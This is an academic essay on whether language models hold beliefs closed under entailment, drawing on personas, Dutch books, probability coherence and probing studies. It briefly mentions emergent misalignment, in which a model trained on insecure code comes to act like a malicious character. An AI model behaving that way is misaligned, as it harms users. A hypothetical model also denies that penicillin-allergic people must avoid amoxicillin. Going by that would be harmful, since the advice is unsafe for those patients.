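According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers prefers the thread because whatever we are talking to should last through the conversation. They defend the virtual instance against the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who argues that only the transcript and the fixed weights connect one step of a conversation to the next. They reply that the network stores information about each token it processes and draws on that information when processing later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 uses 64,000 such connections to earlier tokens. Birch could answer that the system can recompute all of this from the transcript and the weights. Still, the reply shows that much more than the text of the transcript shapes each answer.

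The choice of what counts as a believer affects what a closure test measures. A tester might take 100 samples for each of p, p → q and q, all in separate conversations. If each virtual instance is a separate believer, the tester has asked 300 believers one question each, so none of them has affirmed both p and p → q and then failed to affirm q.

This doesn't remove the failure. All 300 conversations began with the same network and instructions, so we can infer from the rates how each one was disposed to answer before its question arrived. A tester could make the same comparison later in a conversation by copying it and asking a different question in each copy. If a single instance is disposed to affirm p, to affirm p → q and to hedge about q, the puzzle remains.

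Beckmann and Butlin propose two further candidates for the believer, a persona as it appears in one conversation and a persona that belongs to the model as a whole. Some of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave like a broadly malicious character in unrelated conversations. Researchers have also found directions in models' internal activity that correspond to such characters. Personas meet the demand that critics make of fragments, because there are far fewer personas than prompts, and a change in one kind of answer predicts changes in many others.

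A persona and a fragment can still be hard to tell apart. The model with the false law of gravity might have one set of beliefs for calculating and another for criticising, or it might play a student in one conversation and a critic in the other. A tester could ask the model to calculate an orbit while it is criticising the text. It should use the false law if its beliefs depend on the task, and the true law if they depend on the persona.

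We can also divide a system into too many believers. Beckmann and Butlin report that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman look for entities whose behaviour we can predict by ascribing coherent and fairly simple beliefs and desires, provided that we don't divide the system too finely. Without that proviso, we could attribute every inconsistency to a change of believer and end up with one believer per prompt, which would be as uninformative as one fragment per prompt.

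### A majority vote among personas

Suppose that a model plays three personas equally often, and that the beliefs of each are consistent and closed under entailment.

| Persona | p | p → q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist | yes | yes | yes |
| A sceptic about allergy warnings | yes | no | no |
| A patient who thinks amoxicillin is not a penicillin | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

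A tester who pools the samples and accepts the majority answer will record that the model believes p and p → q but denies q, even though no persona holds that combination of views. Social choice theorists, who study how groups combine individual views, call this a discursive dilemma. It can't be removed by a stricter rule. If the pharmacist answers 84% of the time and the other two personas 8% each, the acceptance rates for p, p → q and q are 92%, 92% and 84%, so a 90% rule accepts p and p → q but doesn't accept q.

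A mixture of this kind can explain only some failures of closure. A closed persona that affirms p and p → q also affirms q, so the share of samples affirming q is at least the share that comes from personas affirming both premises. That share is at least the rate for p plus the rate for p → q, minus 1, which is the same bound that coherent probabilities obey. The bound holds even if some personas withhold judgment. If a model affirms p in 97% of samples, p → q in 95% and q in 60%, its answers can't come from a fixed mixture of closed personas, because such a mixture would affirm q in at least 92% of samples.

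Incoherent rates therefore mean that either at least one persona's beliefs aren't closed under entailment, or the question affects which persona answers. For example, a request for medical advice might bring out a cautious persona more often than a question about chemistry does. To tell which explanation is right, a tester can specify one persona in the instructions and ask it all three questions. If the failure persists, pooling personas did not cause it.

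The two-hop experiments suggest that the failures occur within a single persona, since asking where Russ's spouse was born seems unlikely to bring out a persona that doesn't know who Russ's spouse is.

### Many authors in one model

In two companion studies from around the time ChatGPT appeared, Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson proposed that discursive dilemmas explain real inconsistencies in language models. During its initial training, a model picks up views from a great many authors without checking them against one another. The combined views may be inconsistent even if every author is consistent. DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?* summarises both studies.

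Their computational experiments supported both parts of this hypothesis. The models formed their initial judgments by aggregating the views in their training texts, and the resulting dilemmas could explain contradictions among the judgments.

The hypothesis fits tests at temperature zero especially well, because the model then gives its most probable answer. If its probabilities reflect how many authors hold each view, that answer is in effect a majority vote. This could account for some of the cases in Ward and colleagues' test where GPT-4 accepted two premises and rejected the conclusion. Majority voting can't account for rates that break the bound, unless different questions draw on different authors. Companies now train models extensively to act as one helpful assistant, which may change how closely the models' answers follow the balance of opinion in the original texts.

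Betz and Richardson also tried to reduce the contradictions. They had the model generate statements of its beliefs and of what followed from them, then trained it on that text. They compare this process to reflective equilibrium, the philosophical method of adjusting principles and particular judgments until they fit together. DebateLab@KIT reports that this self-training substantially reduced inconsistency but did not always eliminate it. In the companion study, which replaced yes-or-no beliefs with credences, self-training also allowed a newly acquired belief to spread through the rest of the model's beliefs.

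These results matter for deciding what holds the belief. Written reasoning adds a missing consequence only to the current conversation. Self-training changes the network, so the consequence can appear in later conversations that share only the network. If it reliably does, the case for ascribing the belief to the trained model is stronger.

Later work has explored related methods on a larger scale. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) try to explain why models can become more accurate without outside feedback, in some cases matching models trained on correct answers. According to their theory, several such methods, including debate between models, exactly or approximately maximise the joint probability of a whole set of answers, where the model assigns each answer a probability given the ones before it. They call the logarithm of this joint probability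 coherence.

For example, suppose a model answers "yes" to p with probability 0.97, to p → q with probability 0.95 once p is in the context, and to q with probability 0.99 once both are. The probability that it affirms all three is about 0.91, while the probability that it affirms p and p → q but answers "no" to q is about 0.01. Maximising coherence would select "yes" for q, even if the model affirms q only 60% of the time when asked about it alone. Qiu and colleagues search for the best set of answers by repeatedly picking one question and drawing a new answer to it, given the current answers to all the others.

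Coherence in this sense isn't logical consistency. If many people hold the same mistaken combination of views, that combination may be highly predictable to a model trained on their writing. Qiu and colleagues' guarantee has a similar limit, because it depends on how closely the original model's probabilities match the process that generates the correct answers. In preliminary experiments, coherence was a better guide to truthfulness than asking a model to judge the answers. But a model can remove a contradiction by giving up a true belief, so a drop in inconsistency doesn't by itself show that the answers have improved.

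## One graded belief behind many answers

A model's stated beliefs can't settle whether it has one graded belief state, but its other behaviour can help. If a single degree of belief underlies everything a model says and decides about some matter, an observer should be able to use some of its answers to predict the rest. Smolin and Wilder (2026) built a test on this idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They start from the view that a system has beliefs if ascribing them predicts its actions well enough, but don't claim that this view is correct.

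### A hidden number for each case

In one of Smolin and Wilder's tasks, each case describes a patient who may have chronic kidney disease. They suppose that the model has a degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, that the patient has the disease. Nobody can observe z, so they estimate it from the model's answers to 16 different prompts about the same patient.

1. Each case has a single value of z.
2. Once z is fixed, the 16 answers are independent of one another. If a model that reports a high probability of disease also tends to recommend screening, z has to account for the connection.
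3. For each yes-or-no decision j, the log-odds of "yes" are αⱼ + βⱼ × (the log-odds of z), with βⱼ positive. The log-odds of a probability x are log(x/(1 − x)), and statisticians call this kind of formula a logit link.
4. When the prompt asks for a probability, the reported number follows a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, whose average is z.
5. The researchers estimate α, β and the spread of the Beta distribution from one set of cases. For a new case, they infer z from some of the answers and use it to predict the others.

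Each decision has a threshold, the value of z at which the model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no". The parameter β controls how sharply the model's behaviour changes around that threshold. If the threshold for screening is 10% and β is 3, a model with z at 20% recommends screening about 92% of the time, and a model with z at 5% recommends it about 10% of the time.

The restrictions in steps 3 and 4 matter because a single number can encode any behaviour if the rules for decoding it are flexible enough. Calling z a degree of belief is more reasonable if every "yes" has to become more likely as z rises.

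### How well the number predicts

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models at temperature 1 on 500 cases in each of three domains. Besides the patients, the cases covered players in recorded games of Werewolf, any of whom might secretly be a werewolf, and social science experiments, where the model judged which of two conditions had the higher average outcome.

The 16 outputs were a numerical probability, two multiple-choice ratings of likelihood, and 13 decisions. One decision was a plain recommendation, and the other 12 came in three framings with four settings each. In one prompt, for example, the model is instructed to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10%. In another, missing a case is nine times as bad as screening a healthy patient. In a third, the model can take a bet that gains nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. Someone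 who cares only about the expected result should switch from "no" to "yes" at 10% in all three.

The researchers predicted the decisions from the three reports of likelihood, and the reports from the decisions. They measured concordance, or how often the predictions put two cases in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and z explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower.

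For the best models, the predictions also held up in a framing or a domain not used in the fitting, even when both were new. A single stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance above chance. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions.

The strongest model switched from "no" to "yes" close to whatever probability the prompt implied. If z merely tracked how ill the patient looks, that would explain why the answers line up, but not as easily why the model switched where it did. Weaker models switched at different points in different framings, and often accepted a bet only at a higher z. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models still have degrees of belief, but that these may not be probabilities.

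### From affirmation rates to degrees of belief

The logit link changes what we can conclude from the amoxicillin counts. If affirming a sentence is a decision, with a threshold of 0.9 and a β of 5 for all three sentences, we can estimate the model's degree of belief in each sentence from how often the model affirms it.

| Sentence | Rate of affirmation | Degree of belief |
|---|---|---|
| p | 97% | 0.947 |
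| p → q | 95% | 0.942 |
| q | 60% | 0.907 |

These degrees of belief are coherent, because the degree of belief in q only has to be at least 0.947 + 0.942 − 1 = 0.889. The rates fall 32 points short of the bound, but the model's degrees of belief may still satisfy it. If β were 3, they would be incoherent by about 1.5 points. A tester can't work out β or the threshold from the counts alone, so finding the degrees of belief requires other kinds of answers about the same sentences.

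### Belief during reasoning

Smolin and Wilder also examined how much z depends on the trained network and how much on the particular conversation. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning, then sampled five probability estimates after each piece. About half of the variation in the estimates for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

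In a related experiment, answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped to predict answers that followed another, but answers that followed the same reasoning usually predicted each other better. So the beliefs in different conversations with the same network tend to be similar at the start, and reasoning can then make them differ.

### Coherence between different matters

A good fit shows that one belief lies behind many answers about one matter, but not that beliefs about different matters are coherent with each other, because each case concerns a single yes-or-no question and has its own z. If a tester applied the method separately to p, p → q and q, the results might be 0.97, 0.95 and 0.60. Each number could predict the answers about its own sentence very well, even though no coherent probability distribution assigns all three.

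Yamin and colleagues, who compared language models' stated probabilities with their medical decisions, also tested whether the probabilities were consistent with one another. A disease's overall probability should equal the average of its probabilities in patients with and without some attribute, weighted by how common each group is. If 30% of patients have high blood pressure, and the disease has a probability of 40% in that group and 10% in the other, its overall probability should be 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 19%. The language models' overall probabilities were typically much further from the weighted average than those of a conventional statistical predictor. Models whose decisions fitted their stated probabilities did not necessarily do well on this test, so one kind of coherence is poor evidence for the other.

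Newer models can do much better. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) applied the same law to seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In one task, the model saw reports on a claim together with the track records of the sources. In separate conversations, it estimated the probability of the claim, the probability that a particular source was careful, and the probability of the claim both if that source was careful and if it was careless. The direct estimate of the claim's probability differed from the one implied by the other answers by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

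Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings to separate instability from lasting incoherence. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large discrepancies on average. GLM's mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would reduce them. A large part of Gemini's persisted across wordings. The models did worst on claims made up of several linked parts. On those claims, Gemini's discrepancies were largest when the prompt described the evidence only in words. Models that reasoned longer were not more coherent. The main comparison used only 90 items, so small differences between models mean little.

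### A Dutch book against the amoxicillin answers

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees someone a loss. To construct one, we treat a model's probability for a sentence as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the sentence is true and nothing if false. This assumes that an agent who gives an event a probability of 0.6 should be willing to buy a ticket on that event for up to 0.60 or sell it for at least 0.60, as Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) state in *From Prompts to Posteriors*.

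Suppose the amoxicillin rates are the model's prices. A trader sells the model a ticket on p for 0.97 and a ticket on p → q for 0.95, then buys a ticket on q from it for 0.60. The model has spent a net 0.97 + 0.95 − 0.60 = 1.32.

| World | Model collects on p and p → q | Model pays out on q | Model's overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: p and q true | 2 | 1 | −0.32 |
| 2: only p true | 1 | 0 | −0.32 |
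| 3: only q true | 1 | 1 | −1.32 |
| 4: neither true | 1 | 0 | −0.32 |

The model loses at least 0.32, which equals the shortfall of 32 points. With the counts of 92, 92 and 84, it would spend 1.00 on the same tickets, break even in three worlds and lose only in world 3, so these bets would not be a Dutch book.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that prices on a finite set of events allow no Dutch book if and only if they fit some probability distribution. A tester who searches for the best set of bets therefore checks every probability constraint at once.

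A model that answers differently when a sentence is reworded is also open to a Dutch book. Suppose it affirms one wording of q in 48 of 50 samples and another in 12 of 50, and we treat those rates as its betting prices. A trader can sell it a bet that pays 1 if q is true for 0.96 under the first wording, buy the same bet back for 0.24 under the second, and keep 0.72 whether or not q is true. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) predicted that language models would be vulnerable to Dutch books, and reported that ChatGPT was, because it missed equivalences between sentences.

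These tests involve no real money, and a model might refuse the bets. The weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's study were more reluctant to act when the prompt described a bet, so their stated probabilities were not the prices at which they would bet. The guaranteed loss is best read as a measure of how incoherent a set of answers is.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use it in this way. Let tᵢ be 1 in a world where sentence i is true and 0 where it is false, and let bᵢ be the number of tickets the trader buys on it, with a negative number for tickets sold. Their measure is:

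Arbitrage profit = the largest value, over all bets with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1, of the lowest value across worlds of Σ bᵢ(tᵢ − Pᵢ)

The result equals the smallest d such that moving each price by at most d can make the set coherent. For the amoxicillin prices, d is 0.32/3, or about 0.107. Lowering p and p → q by d and raising q by d gives about 0.863, 0.843 and 0.707, which just satisfy the bound.

### What the Dutch books found

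Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about a stock's next-day return, given its returns over the previous 60 days. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about 14 events, such as the return falling in the second range, or in either the second or the third. They asked each question in a separate conversation. In one example, the probabilities for two neighbouring ranges were 0.4000 and 0.3833, but the probability for the two combined was 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833. A trader betting at these probabilities could make about 0.011 per unit staked.

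Average profit per unit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, with the others, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in between. More coherent models also tended to forecast more accurately, although accuracy varied much less.

In further experiments, GPT-OSS-120B's coherence depended heavily on the prompt. Adding a remark that the user's gut feeling was 70% greatly increased incoherence. Averaging five runs helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same every time. But when all 14 questions appeared in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. Filbry and colleagues distinguish asking the questions in separate chats, which tests whether one distribution fits all of a model's conversations, from asking them in a single chat, which tests the weaker claim that the model is coherent within one context.

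Andrews and Sarkar note that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not match its beliefs. This objection is fair, but it is weaker for capable models if their stated probabilities predict their decisions as well as Smolin and Wilder found.

### Closure as a constraint on probabilities

When belief comes in degrees, each closure principle becomes a constraint on probabilities.

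| Closure principle | Constraint on a coherent agent |
|---|---|
| Implication | If φ entails ψ, then P(ψ) ≥ P(φ) |
| Believed implication | P(ψ) ≥ P(φ) + P(φ → ψ) − 1 |
| Logical equivalence | If φ and ψ are equivalent, then P(φ) = P(ψ) |
| Conjunction | P(φ and ψ) ≥ P(φ) + P(ψ) − 1 |
| All tautologies | P(φ) = 1 for every tautology φ |

An agent that accepts p and p → q no longer has to accept q outright, but it must limit its doubt about q, where doubt is 1 minus the probability. The logician Ernest Adams proved that doubt about the conclusion of a valid argument can be at most the sum of the doubts about its premises, however many there are. With 20 premises at 0.99 each, the conclusion needs a probability of at least 0.80. With 100 such premises, the minimum falls to 0, so the theorem sets no limit on doubt about the conclusion.

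A model can therefore satisfy these constraints just by being unsure. In *JevBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models' probabilities are consistent with each other, the lower bound for a conjunction was zero or less in 84% of the tests, so no answer in those tests could have violated it. A useful test of closure needs premises that the model is nearly certain of.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proposes defining understanding by such constraints. A model understands a vocabulary to degree (k, ε) if a trader who bets on at most k logically related claims cannot guarantee a profit above ε per unit staked. The three amoxicillin prices pass every test with two claims because no two of them conflict, but they fail with three claims if ε is 0.10.

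Dragonevskiy measured four small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their answers to questions in the same format were mostly close to coherent, but the gaps were larger between formats, such as yes-or-no questions in Russian and true-or-false questions in English. On tests with the same form as the amoxicillin example, median profits were 0.35 to 0.50 per unit.

Those last figures can't be strong evidence of closure failure. A trader gains only one third per unit staked against a model that is certain of p and p → q and certain that q is false, because the stake has to cover three tickets. Medians above one third must come largely from other conflicts, such as rejecting both p and p → q, which is inconsistent only on the logician's reading of "if". Dragonevskiy treats these tests as exploratory because people often use "if" differently.

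Calling this property understanding also seems too generous, because a model that gives every claim a probability of 0.5 is coherent. Dragonevskiy found that some models drifted into doing this when trained only to answer correctly and avoid losing bets. Adding a penalty for inaccurate probabilities largely prevented this in the smallest model. The paper has not had outside peer review, and its results may not hold for larger models.

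### Omniscience returns

Graded belief relaxes closure only for inferences that combine premises. The constraints for implication, equivalence and tautologies are as strict as before, so a perfectly coherent agent is certain of every tautology, however long. The sentences it is certain of are also closed under entailment, because if p and p → q both have a probability of 1, the bound gives q a probability of 1. Hintikka's agent is the special case where we consider only these certainties and count a world as open if its probability is above zero.

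Coherence requires an agent to get arithmetic right without doing any calculation. Since 391 is 17 times 23 in every possible world, a coherent agent gives "391 is a prime number" a probability of 0. A model that gives it 0.7 will buy a ticket that pays only if 391 is prime, and so is sure to lose money. But only a trader who has found the factors knows that the ticket is worthless. The sure loss shows that the model has not done the calculation, but 0.7 may still have been a reasonable guess.

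A model also could not check its own coherence in general. Thirty independent atomic sentences allow over a billion possible worlds. Deciding whether a set of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

Dragonevskiy limits the trader to make the standard achievable, but limiting the number of claims is not enough. Elga and Rayo's point about long proofs with obvious steps applies here too. If a trader can't profit from any single step, the model must be at least as sure of the last line as of the first. Only the tolerance ε leaves room for missed consequences. If ε is 0.005, the probability can fall by one percentage point per step, because the trader has to split the stake between two tickets. After 100 steps, a model that was certain of the first line can be certain that the last one is false.

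## How much incoherence a believer can show

No finite system can be perfectly coherent, so if belief required perfect coherence, nobody would believe anything. But a system might be too incoherent to have beliefs. Suppose someone says that amoxicillin is a penicillin, denies that it is a drug, and claims that penicillins are a kind of bird. We would doubt that this person has any belief about amoxicillin, even though the first claim is correct.

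Applied to language models, the argument runs as follows:

1. A state is a belief only if it belongs to a network of states governed by norms of coherence.
2. Language models' answers often violate those norms.
3. So the states behind the answers are not beliefs.

The philosopher Donald Davidson's view supports the first premise. He held that we can make sense of someone's beliefs only if they form a largely coherent system (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*).

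People violate the norms too. David Lewis had three beliefs about the layout of Princeton that could not all be true, and someone can believe that a box holds thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs without believing that it holds 156 eggs. If any violation ruled out belief, the argument would show that people have no beliefs either. The argument therefore depends on the word "largely", which doesn't specify how much incoherence a believer can show.

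### A definition that demands every consequence

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. One of them, based on work by the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, treats knowledge as true belief but sets a high standard for belief, which they write as belief+. A model believes+ φ if and only if:

- it has high confidence in φ;
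- it believes everything that φ entails;
- it believes nothing that entails not-φ.

Taken literally, nobody believes+ anything, because every sentence entails infinitely many others. In practice, Fierro and colleagues recommend testing a large sample of consequences.

Fierro and colleagues illustrate the definition of belief+ with Llama 3 8B, which answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers entail that platypuses are not mammals, so they conclude that the model does not believe+ that platypuses are mammals. But many people would give the same three answers, because they treat "mammals do not lay eggs" as a generalisation with exceptions. Fierro and colleagues credit the model with knowing that platypuses are mammals on a looser definition, which considers only relevant consequences and allows for exceptions.

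Their verdict also depends on joining two answers into one sentence, because neither answer alone entails that platypuses are not mammals. Without that step, the definition is far too strict about single sentences but does not rule out the amoxicillin failure, because neither premise alone entails q.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 11% said that language models know things and 54% said that they do not. The computer scientists were almost evenly divided, with 34% saying that models know things and 31% saying that they do not. In both groups, more people accepted that models could know things in principle than said that they already do. Fierro and colleagues did not tell respondents that the true-belief definition involves closure, so the answers do not show how much coherence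 respondents would require. The answers also date from 2024 and concern much weaker models than today's.

### Breaking a norm or not being subject to it

Hofweber and colleagues distinguish between being irrational and being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fall short of a norm that applies to them, while a toaster is arational because norms of rationality do not apply to it. Incoherent answers show that a model falls short of the norms of coherence, but concluding that it has no beliefs requires showing that those norms do not apply to it at all.

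Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether a language model's internal states should be coherent depends on what those states are for. A false belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant when you aren't. Internet text is full of contradictions, so if a model is trained only to predict that text, requiring it to be coherent would conflict with what it is trained to do. People, by contrast, learn from the world, which contains no contradictions.

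A model trained to be truthful falls short of that aim whenever its states conflict, because inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true. The training has to select for truth, so using text that happens to be true is not enough. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the objection that human raters can reward only what they believe to be true.

For degrees of belief, James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate in every possible world. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared differences between each credence and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one. For example, suppose a model's credences in p, p → q and q are 0.97, 0.95 and 0.60. The coherent credences 0.863, 0.843 and 0.707 have a lower Brier score in every possible world.

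| World | Brier score of the incoherent credences | Brier score of the coherent credences |
|---|---|---|
| 1: p and q true | 0.163 | 0.129 |
| 2: only p true | 1.263 | 1.229 |
| 3: only q true | 1.103 | 0.856 |
| 4: neither true | 1.303 | 1.269 |

The coherent credences are more accurate whatever the facts about amoxicillin are. An agent that aims at accuracy therefore has a reason to be coherent, but a system that aims only to reproduce its training text does not.

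On this account, incoherence alone can't show that a model lacks beliefs. It can't easily show that the model is irrational either. A chatbot has been trained both to match contradictory text and to be truthful, and an inconsistency could come from the first kind of training. To separate the effects of the two, Hofweber and colleagues describe a companion experiment that trained a model from scratch on data with a controlled amount of incoherence. The model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the data were. They take this as support for the view that rational norms influence the model, but the support is weak because a system that only imitated its data would show the same pattern.

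### Prediction and disposition

Interpretationists hold that a system's beliefs are the ones we ascribe when we interpret its behaviour as well as possible, assuming it is broadly rational. Goldstein and Lederman use a version of this view to identify believers in language models. Incoherence counts against belief on this view because it causes predictions based on coherent beliefs to fail.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have robust internal representations of the world, but leave open whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that belief also requires. They think the crucial issue is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals, and they find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. Smolin and Wilder have since strengthened the case by finding that one inferred degree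 of belief predicts many of a capable model's answers about a single matter.

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, compares beliefs to personality traits. To be an extravert is to be disposed to act, think and feel as extraverts do, whatever mechanism is responsible. Similarly, to believe something is to have the dispositions that we associate with believing it. For Schwitzgebel these include dispositions to have conscious experiences, so he introduces a separate term, belief*, for systems that may not be conscious. A language model believes* φ if:

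- it consistently affirms φ when asked;
- it often brings up φ when φ is relevant to something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies φ, claims not to know whether φ, or denies something that follows straightforwardly from φ and its other beliefs*;
- when φ and its other beliefs* straightforwardly imply ψ, and ψ matters to what it is about to write, it commonly states ψ or becomes readier to do so;
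- these dispositions are fairly stable unless it encounters new evidence.

Words such as "commonly" and "straightforwardly" are deliberately vague. They allow a believer to overlook the 156 eggs, or a distant consequence of a mathematical theorem, but not to keep overlooking obvious consequences.

Schwitzgebel judged in 2025 that language models did not generally meet these conditions. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He thought models did much better with common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Potash's tests of models from late 2026 suggest that the best models have since become quite coherent on some harder questions too. Schwitzgebel recommends ascribing a belief* whenever doing so is good enough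 for the purpose, so the answer may vary by model and topic.

### Confidence in phrasings

A more radical sceptic could say that a model's confidence attaches to phrasings and not to the propositions they express. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report evidence that small changes in a task's wording can make a model's performance collapse. Sceptics take this as a sign that models rely on familiar patterns and do not understand the task. Fierro and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin", but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". If a model's answers generally varied like this, we could say which sentences it tends to produce, but not what it believes about Germany.

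Hofweber and colleagues consider a related worry, that a model's probabilities belong to tokens rather than propositions. They reply by defining the model's credence in φ as its probability of assenting when asked "Is it the case that φ?", divided by its probability of either assenting or dissenting. This connects token probabilities to a proposition, but only through a particular wording of the question. A model that assents to one wording of q 96% of the time and to another 24% of the time, and otherwise dissents, would have two credences in q. The definition therefore answers the worry only if the model's replies are reasonably stable across wordings.

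Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment on the board game Othello that provides better evidence. Researchers trained a language model on lists of moves without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained probes to read from its internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Since different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, the model's internal activity seems to carry information about the state of the game, not just about the text it received.

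This shows that text prediction can produce representations of something beyond the text, at least in a small game, but not that these representations are beliefs. As Hofweber and colleagues point out, tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife without the snow knowing anything about it.

A change of answer after rewording can also have more than one explanation. Millière and Buckner note that a system may perform badly on a task for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, so a model might have a belief but misread an unusual question about it. Scepticism about propositions is most plausible for topics where harmless rewording often reverses a model's answers, and much less plausible for facts the model states correctly in almost any wording.

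### Four conditions on an internal representation

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs in a language model, so they look for internal representations of truth. They propose four conditions for calling such a representation belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it is consistent across logically related sentences and across different ways of saying the same thing.
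- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to decide what to output, so altering it changes the output in appropriate ways.

All four requirements can be met to different degrees. Coherence means that full beliefs should be logically consistent "or near enough", and that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, though not perfectly. The method of reading beliefs should also work for combinations of sentences. If it works for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it should work for "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

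Herrmann and Levinstein want enough coherence to see the model as having roughly one view of the world, but they do not set a minimum score. They say, for example, that they would not know what to make of a model with very different degrees of belief in "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven". The second sentence follows from the first but is not equivalent to it, so the condition covers obvious consequences as well as paraphrases. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach. It found little exact coherence in language models, but treats approximate coherence as useful and departures from it as something to investigate.

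Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier work shows why coherence matters. They tested probes that other researchers had trained to detect whether a model represented a sentence as true. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had probably picked up something that coincided with truth in the original sentences. Coherence isn't enough by itself, though, since a representation of what is true in an imaginary world could be perfectly coherent.

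In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four conditions on language models. They applied simple probes to the residual stream, which carries information about each token from layer to layer, and to the activity of single attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Large models distinguished strongly between true and false statements |
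| Coherence | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | Probes trained on varied data found directions of truth that were consistent across subjects |
| Use | Shifting internal activity along these directions reliably changed the models' behaviour |

The results were most encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism, which identifies mental states by the role they play in a system.

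Coherence was the weakest of the four results, which is a little surprising because accuracy was strong and high accuracy limits incoherence. Suppose a probe classifies the sentences in many triples of the form p, p → q and q as true or false, and gets 5% of the sentences in each position wrong. At most 15% of the triples then contain an error, so at most 15% can be classified inconsistently. Moderate coherence is therefore more likely to reflect trouble with unfamiliar kinds of sentence, or with exact degrees of confidence, than frequent contradictions about familiar facts. Mendozza and Søgaard measured coherence partly by applying probes across different datasets, which fits this explanation. A low score can also result from the probe's limitations, since a model might represent truth coherently in a form that a simple probe can't detect.

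### Applying the positions to amoxicillin

Suppose two models each affirm p in 97 of 100 samples and p → q in 95, where q is the claim that people allergic to penicillin need to avoid amoxicillin. One model hedges, affirming q in 60 samples and saying it is unsure in the other 40. The other denies q in 90 samples, telling the user that people with this allergy need not avoid the drug.

| Position | Too much incoherence for belief | The denying model |
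|---|---|---|
| Coherence as a norm for states that aim at truth | No particular amount | An irrational believer, if its training aimed at truth |
| Interpretationism | So much that no coherent set of beliefs predicts the behaviour well | Probably has no beliefs on this matter, unless its actions follow a clearer pattern |
| Dispositionalism (belief*) | Frequent failure to draw obvious consequences, or frequent denial of them | Believes* at most one of p, p → q and not-q |
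| Four conditions on a representation | No fixed limit, but more incoherence makes a state less belief-like | Depends on how it represents the three sentences internally |
| Scepticism about propositions | Answers that often change with the wording | May still have beliefs, if it denies q in every wording |

The hedging model is an easy case for the interpretationist. If we ascribe to it belief in p, p → q and q, we correctly predict 252 of its 300 answers, and we can attribute the rest to caution about medical advice. For the denying model, no consistent ascription predicts more than 202 of the 300 answers, whereas the inconsistent list of p, p → q and not-q predicts 282. When a bare list of answers predicts so much better than any consistent set of beliefs, ascribing beliefs adds little. The interpretationist could still look for fragments or personas that are each coherent, but these would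 also have to predict the model's behaviour on other questions.

Schwitzgebel's conditions allow the hedging model to believe* p and p → q without quite believing* q. It commonly affirms q, as believing* the two premises requires, but it answers that it doesn't know whether q is true too often to believe* q. So belief* can fail to be closed under believed implication, unlike the coherent set of beliefs an interpretationist ascribes.

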